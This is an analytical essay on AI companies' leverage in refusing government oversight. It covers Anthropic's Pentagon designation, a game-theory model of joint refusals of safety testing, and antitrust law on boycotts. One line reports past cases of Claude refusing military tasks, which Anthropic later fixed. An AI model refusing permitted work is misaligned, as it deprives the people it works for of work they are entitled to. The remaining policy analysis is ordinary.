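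In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find weaknesses in this reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also cited past cases where Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The lawyers ask whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk.

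The two rulings are compatible on the legal definitions, because the laws use different words, but they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that officials were retaliating for what Anthropic had said. The D.C. Circuit majority, working from the same facts, agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon was responding to a failed contract negotiation.

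This disagreement matters because a developer that publicly explains its refusal to take part in oversight gains a possible free-speech defence, but has to show that officials punished the explanation and not the refusal itself. That is hard to show when the developer refuses and explains why in the same week. A developer that quietly declined a test would not have this defence, but it would also give officials less reason to make an example of it.

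The second law might not apply to a refusal to be tested. The D.C. Circuit relied on limits that Anthropic had built into a product the Pentagon was using, and a developer that refuses CAISI testing has not changed its product. A defence official could still argue that an untested model is an unknown risk, and under the majority's reading the company's good intentions would not help it.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek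 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. Full courts rarely do this, but he points out that since 2018 this one has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November.

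### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a small loss. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $14 billion in February 2026.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the value of the whole contract. No court has tested that figure in a claim for damages, but losses beyond the contract are plausible, because a contractor that has to keep Claude out of its military work may find it simpler to stop using Claude everywhere. After the appeal ruling, contractors must still remove Anthropic's products from work for the department when its contracting officers tell them to, but the rest of the federal government is free to use those products.

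Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the day after Trump's order. On 19 November the company went public and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares, priced at $83, closed the first day at $97.17. They had fallen to about $87 by the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could do without the Pentagon, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the dispute.

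The administration also did not cut Anthropic off completely. In May, while the designation was in force, Michael called the company's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find software flaws, and said the whole government was dealing with it. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI that spring. Four days after losing the appeal, Amodei signed the White House accord. The government can evidently punish a company as a supplier and still want information from it.

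### Strength or indifference

| Refusal | Cost to the developer | What the developer gained | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leaving the EU (2023) | Two days of bad publicity | Probably nothing | None |
| Meta, EU Code (2025) | No known fine; no place on the signatory taskforce | No commitments beyond the Act | A prominent signature |
| xAI, most of the EU Code (2025) | No known fine | No extra commitments on copyright and transparency | Part of a signature |
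| Meta, CAISI agreement (2026) | News coverage as the last holdout | Control over who tests its models, as far as is known | An early look at models that trailed the best |
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms (2026) | The contract; by its own account, billions in other business | Its two limits; public support | Months spent replacing a model during a war |

Meta's apparent success in refusing, the greatest in the table, is weak evidence of its leverage because officials did not try hard to bring it in. Officials in Brussels could not impose penalties during the first year and knew that the Act bound Meta anyway. Officials in Washington sent emails, excluded open-weight models from the August scheme and settled for a signature on the accord. A company with the most advanced models could not expect officials to leave it alone in the same way.

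Meta's size may still have helped. European officials considering a fine have to think about how Trump would respond, and he is more likely to defend a large American company than a small one. But this protection depends on his goodwill, which Anthropic did not have in February.

Anthropic is the only one of these developers whose strength a government has tested. It could afford to refuse because almost all its customers were outside the military. A developer that earned half its revenue from federal contracts would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms by the deadline. Anthropic kept its two limits, but being able to refuse gave it little power over the Pentagon, which bought models from companies that would sell on other terms.

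Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that Anthropic would not have been in a stronger position even if no rival could replace Claude. A government has more reason to compel a supplier it cannot replace, so it may issue a legal order instead of just ending the contract. The same could happen in oversight if one company were far ahead and refused to have its models tested.

Altman withdrew his threat in two days, and a similar one from him would now have little effect. Anthropic accepted the loss, so officials should believe it the next time it says it will not do something. But the Pentagon was building a reputation too. It imposed a penalty far larger than the contract, which Lin concluded was meant as a lesson to others. In the following months Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, and Meta signed the accord. They had other reasons, and none of them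 has said publicly that Anthropic's treatment influenced its decision. Their lawyers will have read the rulings, and if the full D.C. Circuit overturns the remaining designation, refusing the government will look less damaging than it did in March.

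## Whether several developers could refuse together

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on its own, and OpenAI made a deal within hours. If every developer with a comparable model had refused, the Pentagon would have had to give way, do without such a model, or force the companies to comply. A coordinated refusal, in which several developers agree to withhold participation until officials meet a demand, would put an oversight body in a similar position, because officials could not rely on the companies that stayed. But each company would be tempted to let the others refuse while it took part.

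### Five developers and a threshold of three

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five developers send their models to a government testing programme that fails if three or more refuse to take part. If it fails, the government makes a concession, such as shorter tests, worth $10 million to each of the five, including any that never refused. Refusing costs each refuser $4 million, perhaps in lost goodwill and government business.

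| Number refusing | Each refuser gets | Each of the others gets | Would anyone change course alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | No, since a lone refuser would lose 4 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | Yes, the refuser would return |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | Yes, a refuser would return or a third company would join |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Yes, a refuser would return and get 10 |
| 5 | 6 | – | Yes, a refuser would return and get 10 |

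With exactly three developers refusing, each refuser gets 6, which is the concession minus the cost. If one of them returned, only two would still be refusing, the programme would survive, and the returning developer would get 0, so each keeps refusing. The two developers that never refused get 10 and have no reason to join the refusal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by being the only one to change course.

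A refusal by all five companies is less stable than a smaller one, even though it looks stronger. Any one company could return while the other four kept refusing, and get 10 instead of 6. Two could return without ending the refusal, but it would collapse if three returned at the same time.

Nobody refusing is also stable, because a company that refuses alone loses 4. All five would gain if three refused, but they could wait indefinitely for someone else to go first. Each would also prefer to be one of the two that stay.

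These figures assume that each refuser is certain its allies will hold firm. If it instead thinks each of the other two will hold firm with probability q, independently of the other, then both hold firm with probability q². Refusing brings an expected gain of 10q² and a certain loss of 4, while returning brings 0. Refusing is therefore better only when 10q² exceeds 4, which requires q above about 0.63. A company that thinks each ally is 60% likely to hold firm will still return, because refusing has an expected gain of 3.6 and a loss of 4.

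Adding a fourth refuser can make a joint refusal less stable. Suppose that four companies are refusing, three are enough for the refusal to work, and each company thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold firm. A company that keeps refusing needs two of the other three to hold firm, which is 97% likely, so its expected gain is about 5.7 after subtracting its losses from refusing. If it returns to the oversight body, it needs all three to hold firm, which is only 73% likely, but its expected gain is 7.3. Once the others are fairly reliable, making them more reliable only increases the temptation to leave the refusing to them.

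The chance to win rivals' contracts can break a joint refusal even when the companies all trust one another. Suppose a company that returns takes contracts worth 8 from the two that are still out. It gets 8 by returning and 6 by holding firm, so it returns. The other two would then each lose 4 and gain nothing, so they return as well. Contracts worth any amount above 6 would have the same effect, and offering them may cost officials little, since the government would have placed them with somebody anyway. The offer can weaken the refusal before anyone accepts it, because if officials make it to all three, each has a new reason to doubt the others, and q falls.

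Officials might also respond to the programme's failure by imposing a compulsory scheme instead of making a concession. If that scheme lowered each developer's payoff by 5, a refuser would end up with −9. Even if all its allies kept refusing, a developer would then benefit from refusing only if the chance of a compulsory scheme were below 40%.

### When a joint refusal can hold

The example suggests six conditions for a coordinated refusal:

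- Few companies have to take part. With three refusers, each must be about 63% sure of each of its allies. If the programme failed only when nine refused, each would have to be about 89% sure of each of the other eight.
- They want the same thing. If officials can satisfy one of the three with something smaller, the other two are left without enough companies.
- Officials can grant it. A testing centre can change its own terms, but it cannot repeal a statute or bind the next president. If there were only a 30% chance that officials could deliver the concession, it would be worth an expected 3, less than the cost of refusing.
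- The costs fall evenly. Three refusers pay 12 between them. If one of them had to pay 11 of that, it would lose 1 even if the refusal succeeded, so it would return.
- Each company can see whether the others are keeping their word. Otherwise one can refuse in public and send its model to the testers in private.
- Nobody can easily take the refusers' place, either by supplying the testers with what they need or by winning the refusers' customers.

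Obstacles to a joint refusal can sometimes be overcome. If one company would bear most of the losses, the others could compensate it, though payments between competitors would draw legal scrutiny. Creating a shared demand where none exists is harder.

### Making the promise binding

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Before making an offer, the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit.

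Developers could copy this by depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if they returned early. In the example, the company tempted by contracts worth 8 would give up only 6 by returning. A deposit of 3 would cut its gain to 5, less than the 6 it would give up, so it would keep refusing. But a contract between rivals to withhold something together may be illegal, and a court that would not enforce it could not make anyone pay the forfeit.

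A public pledge relies on embarrassment instead of money. Schelling noted that union officials sometimes stirred up their members before wage talks, so that the members would think their negotiators incompetent if they settled for much less than the union had demanded. A chief executive who had told staff and customers that the company would not submit another model until officials met its demand would face similar pressure. But a pledge works only if backing down would harm the person who made it, and Altman withdrew his 2023 remark about leaving the EU with little harm to himself.

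Pledges can also lead to lawsuits. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company has to make its pledge specific for rivals to believe it, which also makes the pledge more useful to a plaintiff.

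If three companies announce that they will all stop submitting models on 1 March, none has to go first and face the consequences alone. But a distant deadline gives officials time to find replacements or persuade one company to drop out. The companies could also proceed in steps, such as withdrawing technical help in March and models in April. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into smaller ones because the early steps show whether the party making the threat will carry it out. In this case, the early steps would also show each company whether its allies were reliable before it had risked much.

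A company can make a conditional pledge, promising to refuse only if two others sign the same promise by a certain date. It loses nothing if too few sign, so the fear of acting alone no longer holds companies back. Developers have already discussed slowing down in similar terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs in that case cite a July statement in which leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’* explains that he would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rivals could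 check a numerical limit more easily than a promise to be careful, provided every company measured itself in the same way.

A conditional pledge gets a refusal started but does not stop a company from deserting once officials offer it the other companies' contracts, though the prospect of future disputes might. In the example, a company gains 2 by deserting. If the others would never include it in a refusal again, and the chance of another refusal worth 6 was more than one in three, its expected loss would exceed that gain. This reasoning works best among companies that expect to need each other for years, and is less persuasive in an industry where the leading model changes every few months.

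### Suspension and conditional access

A developer can also withhold only some of its cooperation, which harms it less and gives its allies less reason to drop out. It might suspend cooperation for 60 days, or keep sending models but only under certain terms.

Suppose each of the three refusers loses 1 instead of 4 from a short suspension. If the government still made the full concession, each refuser would need to be only about 32% sure of each ally. Officials would probably concede less to a milder threat. If they offered something worth 4, each refuser would need to be more than 50% sure, which is still below 63%. A suspension is also easy to end without humiliating either side.

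A company that objects to how an oversight body works but still wants its models tested could offer conditional access. For example, it could submit a model to the American testing centre only if the centre's scientists were free to say publicly whether anyone had altered their findings. The centre's superiors could agree to this in a day, and the company would look less self-interested than if it asked for lighter tests. But developers whose models had done badly in testing might not join the demand.

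In practice, companies have bargained over terms without threatening to leave. A draft of Trump's order on frontier models, leaked in May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release. Companies pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners rather than to the public. The companies still got a much shorter review without having to stop cooperating.

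### What the developers of 2026 want

A joint refusal would probably not need many companies to be effective. Losing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would hurt a testing programme most, so refusals by those three might be enough to cripple it.

Developers would struggle to agree on what to ask for, since they disagree even on whether an outside body should be able to stop a release. Anthropic says it should, while Google prefers certification to a discretionary power to block. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI wants CAISI built up as the government's main testing body but does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator should license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Meta opposes any review before release.

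They also differ on state laws, a likely subject for a joint demand because every developer has to deal with them. Anthropic opposes federal override of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. OpenAI treats state laws as a step toward a national standard, and Google has not taken an explicit position. In July nearly every large AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

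These disagreements have already affected policy. In May, Trump called off the signing of the executive order. OpenAI supported the order, but Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had helped persuade the White House to drop it, according to sources cited in Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Musk called such reports false, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Accounts agree more about Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who raised objections in a last-minute call. Trump later signed a reduced version.

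Developers disagreed about the industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. It would test the most advanced models before release, and the US government would oversee it, as it oversees the stockbrokers' regulator, FINRA. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes xAI's Elon Musk calling it "a thoughtful framework overall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

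By September Musk opposed the resulting plan. He, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, separately told Trump they worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says they stalled the plan. Accounts of Zuckerberg's August call differ. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* reports that one person told Politico Zuckerberg had asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

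Musk had welcomed the idea in July as a starting point for discussion, so he may have objected only to the details. Even so, a company deciding whether to rely on its rivals in a joint refusal would remember that one of them had praised the plan and then lobbied against it by September.

In mid-September the companies came closer to acting together. Amodei called for slower development on Saturday the 12th, and four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (the owner of xAI), endorsed a possible pause that weekend. By Tuesday Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, was reporting that criticism had ended any hope of quick action from this "fragile unity". Critics distrusted the companies' motives, partly because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and officials such as Sacks saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the leaders' advantage. None of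 the four had publicly withdrawn, and Olson thought their agreement was still a large step towards regulation. But they had agreed only in principle, so none of them was obliged to slow down on a particular date.

These episodes suggest that the companies that could do the most damage to a testing programme by refusing have little wish to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all asked for more outside checking of some kind, and refusing to be tested would undermine that request. Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang are the chief executives who most dislike new oversight. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Meta's models trailed those of its rivals for most of the year, so testers would have lost less if either had refused.

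Opponents of oversight can also call the president, which takes little effort and appears to have worked at least once. According to Hindustan Times, some officials told AI executives that building consensus in the White House is hard when companies are divided and their chief executives contact Trump directly. So a company that wants light regulation can benefit from the industry's disagreements without arranging a refusal, which in the example means getting the 10 without giving up the 4.

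A joint refusal is more plausible against a specific demand that every developer opposes than against testing in general. Officials might, for example, demand copies of the models' weights, which thieves could then steal from the government. All the leading companies with closed models would have a strong reason to object, and officials could easily drop the demand.

### Chinese models, uneven costs and secrecy

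Chinese open-weight models weaken a joint refusal because American developers cannot bring the makers of those models into it. If all the American developers left, officials could still study the Chinese models, although these are weaker.

The commercial effect may matter more. Olson reports that most of the best open models come from Chinese start-ups and that some American companies already use them to save money. If officials punished three refusing developers by restricting their products, the developers might lose customers to Chinese models. Officials would also want to avoid that, since they want American models to win. Each side could therefore use China to argue that the other should back down.

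Refusing would also hurt some developers far more than others. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA, so the government could hurt Musk's company in areas unrelated to AI. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit in which California accuses it of endangering the public, and refusing tests would give the state's lawyers an argument. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it would risk the least by joining a refusal, but officials could also do without Meta more easily than without the three leaders.

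Developers would also find it hard to check on each other under the White House's testing framework, which CNN calls "opaque" in a report carried by Scripps News. If three companies agreed to stop submitting models, each would have to trust that the others had stopped. A government that wanted to divide them could secretly accept a model from one of them.

Under the September accord, by contrast, the companies make some promises publicly. They are to announce by 31 December how they will implement their internal controls, according to the White House statement relayed by CNA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Regular meetings make it easier for rivals to learn whom they can trust. But these meetings are meant to carry out an agreement with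 the government, so a company would take a considerable risk by using them to organise a refusal.

Zuckerberg's role in the accord also shows that some companies have little need to refuse. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before it was signed. If the account is right, he helped to shape the arrangement that his company, the last large American developer without a testing agreement, joined instead.

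Other businesses are ready to take any seats that developers leave. On 19 November FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council, which wants companies that use AI to have more say in policy. According to *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026), the council complains, among other things, that developers do not have to tell their business customers about incidents they report to regulators. If developers walked out of an advisory body, officials could appoint these companies and say that industry was still represented. JPMorgan could tell officials a lot about how AI fails inside a bank, but it could not give a testing institute an unreleased OpenAI model.

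### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch one without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They do not appear to have announced a launch since then.

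The White House itself encouraged them to work together. It told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a summary of the report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same summary describes what SAFA would do:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
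- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Candidates under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not approached all of them.

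SAFA could make a joint refusal easier, whether or not its founders intend this. A developer that leaves a government programme today looks as if it is avoiding scrutiny. If SAFA were running, its three founding companies could leave together and say that independent auditors were still checking their models to a common standard. SAFA's reports could also show each company whether the others were complying with the shared rules. Losing these three companies would affect a testing programme more than losing any others.

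Officials could respond by giving SAFA's standards legal force and putting a regulator above it, as they did with FINRA. American law requires most stockbrokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and FINRA can expel them. SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in September. A member that disliked a finding could presumably resign, so SAFA could not yet bind its members to anything, including a refusal.

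The three companies' conduct so far suggests they want SAFA as a stopgap. Hassabis's original proposal had developers sharing models voluntarily at first, with the government making the tests compulsory once they had proved reliable. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the body would have to be set up without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. That sounds more like impatience with Washington than a plan to exclude it. But companies that set up such a body while waiting for a regulator can later argue that it makes a regulator unnecessary.

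### Cohere's charge of a cartel

On 13 September, before the plan had a name, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his post, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails. His objection was about who would draft the rules, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

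Two days later, Cohere's CEO told an investment summit in Toronto that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of making AI safe. He said that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise concern and that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar accusation that month, according to the headline of Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

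None of the three companies appears to have answered Gomez directly. When CNN asked about their talks, their representatives declined to comment or did not respond. Altman gave a general defence at a San Francisco conference on 15 September, saying it was "great for our industry to say we want to come together" and to coordinate so that there was time to develop AI safely. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said the three companies could cooperate on safety without the antitrust waiver that Anthropic had proposed. His statement addresses whether the cooperation is legal, but not Gomez's complaint that smaller companies had no part in it.

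Gomez has an interest in seeing the plan fail, since Cohere competes with the three companies. The word "cartel" usually describes companies that fix prices or limit supply, and a body that accredits auditors does neither. The proposed slowdown fits the word better, because companies that agreed to delay better models would be limiting what customers could buy. They might have good safety reasons for the delay, but they would still benefit if no rival could overtake them in the meantime.

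If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly withheld their models from government testers until officials met a demand, it would be more convincing to charge them with using their combined market position to change public policy. Cohere could then offer officials its cooperation and present itself as the responsible alternative. Cohere's models could not replace those of the three companies in a test of the most advanced systems, but its support would help a government argue that the refusal served those companies and not the industry.

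The charge is weaker against SAFA's standards if they apply only to the largest developers. Hassabis's proposal exempted start-ups and academic systems, and the working group did not expect SAFA's first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. But SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, according to 李. Cohere would therefore have to trust a body founded by three of its competitors to decide whether it was exempt.

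## What the law says about refusing together

Aidan Gomez made a political charge when he accused the leading AI companies of forming a cartel. If those companies agreed with one another to withhold their models, a prosecutor or a customer could make a similar charge in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints.

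A company acting alone cannot break section 1, because the offence requires an agreement, as Felstead (2025) stresses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A developer can stop sending models to government testers for almost any reason, unless it is a monopolist trying to shut out rivals. If three developers agree to stop, each can be sued, even though any one of them could lawfully have stopped alone. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. In the worst cases, the Justice Department can seek fines of $100 million and prison sentences of up to ten years.

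Judges treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se". The plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement did harm, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to a good purpose. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Under this rule, the plaintiff usually has to show that the companies have market power, roughly the ability to raise prices without losing customers to rivals.

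### The Washington lawyers' boycott

The leading case on a joint refusal to serve a government began in the criminal courts of Washington, D.C. In 1982 the courts appointed lawyers for poor defendants in about 25,000 cases. Private lawyers took the less serious ones, about 85% of the total. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work, the same rates as in 1970. About 100 "regulars" handled most of these appointments and earned almost all their income from them.

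By 1983 the city council was considering a bill to raise the fees to $35. Nobody testified against it, but it did not pass. The mayor said the city had no money. On 11 August about 100 lawyers agreed to take no new cases after 6 September unless their fees went up. About 90% of the regulars kept to the agreement. Few lawyers were willing to replace them, and within ten days officials believed the system was about to collapse. The mayor offered an immediate increase to $35 and promised to support larger increases later. The council approved the $35 rate unanimously on 20 September, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

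The Federal Trade Commission accused the lawyers' association of fixing prices. The FTC's administrative judge rejected all the association's defences but wanted to dismiss the case anyway, because higher fees would probably give poor defendants better lawyers. The commissioners overruled him. They calculated that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, roughly as much as it had paid these lawyers in total in 1982. They ordered the association not to organise another boycott. An appeals court then told the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power, because the boycott was partly a political message.

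In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. All nine justices agreed that neither the lawyers' wish to change the law nor their free speech rights exempted the boycott from antitrust law. Justice John Paul Stevens was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the boycott had helped defendants, but he held that this made no difference because the lawyers had agreed to cut off supply until the price rose.

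Six justices also held that the boycott was illegal per se. Stevens compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which police can enforce against a skilled driver without proving that the driver endangered anyone.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented on this last point. He wanted the FTC to prove market power before condemning the boycott, because the boycott might have worked by persuading the public, which would make it political action rather than a cartel. He noted that consumer prices had risen 147% since the city last raised the fees, and that newspapers, judges and many city officials supported the lawyers. Justice Harry Blackmun went further, arguing that the lawyers could not have had market power because the city could have ordered members of the bar to represent poor defendants without pay.

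Blackmun's argument would be of little use to American AI developers, since no law lets officials order a company to hand over an unreleased model. But a joint refusal over something other than money might come under the rule of reason. In a footnote answering Brennan, the majority stressed that the lawyers had fixed a price as well as boycotting a customer, and that the boycotts Brennan had cited as deserving milder treatment did not involve prices.

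### What competitors may do together

Competitors may legally lobby together, even for a law that would ruin another business. In the early 1950s, a group of eastern railroads ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, and the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not stop companies from working together to persuade legislators or officials, whatever their motive.

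*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying of the executive branch. A miners' union and large coal companies had asked the labour secretary to set a minimum wage that would make it harder for small mines to sell to the Tennessee Valley Authority. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to agencies and courts, but not to companies that used legal proceedings to keep rivals from being heard there.

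The Washington lawyers said their boycott was also a way of asking for a law. Stevens answered that the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get a law, unlike the railroads, which had wanted a law that would restrain trade. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine therefore protects a letter in which three AI developers ask the government to limit its reviews to 14 days instead of 30, but it doesn't protect an agreement among them to submit no models until the government does so.

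The doctrine also has limits in private standard-setting. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic conduit, or tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit signed up 230 new members to vote against the change, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest producer of steel conduit had no Noerr immunity. The association's members had economic reasons to exclude a rival product, so the Court did not treat the association as a legislature, even though legislatures copied its code.

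The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be in a similar position. If its founders wrote a benchmark that kept a competitor's model off the market, they could not claim immunity merely because they hoped the government would adopt it.

The Constitution protects political boycotts. In the 1960s Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press for equal treatment, and the merchants sued for their losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. Stevens, who wrote that opinion too, distinguished the Washington lawyers because they stood to gain financially, while the residents of Claiborne County were customers asking for rights they already had under the Constitution.

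### Three joint refusals

Suppose that the three leading AI developers consider the following plans.

| Joint act | What they want | Probable treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an advisory council | To protest against political interference | Lawful |
| Withhold models from a testing centre | Softer testing rules | Uncertain; probably the rule of reason |
| Withhold models from government buyers | A higher contract price | Illegal per se |

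Leaving the council is the safest way for the companies to refuse together. They do not sell their seats, so leaving does not reduce supply or raise prices. A joint statement explaining why they left is political speech, and probably would be even if they were protesting a rule that would cost them money, because companies can lobby for selfish reasons. The main danger is in the planning, since executives who meet to discuss resigning might also discuss release dates or prices, and a plaintiff could later obtain their messages.

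In the second plan, the developers stop submitting models to the testing centre until officials agree to, say, shorter reviews. They could argue that no market is involved, because they would not be fixing a price and the centre does not buy the models it tests. But shorter reviews would get their products to customers sooner, and in *Allied Tube* the court said that Noerr does not protect boycotts meant to extract "higher prices or other economic advantages from the government". The protection for political boycotts would not help much either, because the developers would profit.

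The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before deciding which treatment to pay for. A group of Indiana dentists agreed not to supply them, arguing that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might deny patients the care they needed. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding that the agreement was illegal under the rule of reason, even though it did not set prices. The dentists had withheld something that customers wanted, and without the agreement some would probably have supplied it to attract patients.

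A developer might likewise submit its models to government testers to win the trust of hospitals and banks. If the three developers agreed not to, their customers would lose that reassurance. The developers could still escape liability because the insurers were paying for the treatment they wanted to check, whereas a testing centre is not a customer. This defence would be weaker if federal agencies made testing a condition of buying a model.

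The facts that make a joint refusal effective would also help a plaintiff. If officials cannot get equally good models elsewhere, that is evidence of market power. Reports the companies send one another to show they are keeping their word would help prove the agreement, and a conditional pledge is close to a written agreement.

The third plan closely matches what the Washington lawyers did. Suppose each of the three developers charges the government $100 million a year, and they jointly refuse to work for it until each gets $120 million. The government would then pay an extra $60 million a year and could sue for three times that, $180 million. It could collect all of it from any one of the three, including a company that had gained only $20 million. The Justice Department also normally doesn't prosecute the first company to confess, so each would have a reason to report the others.

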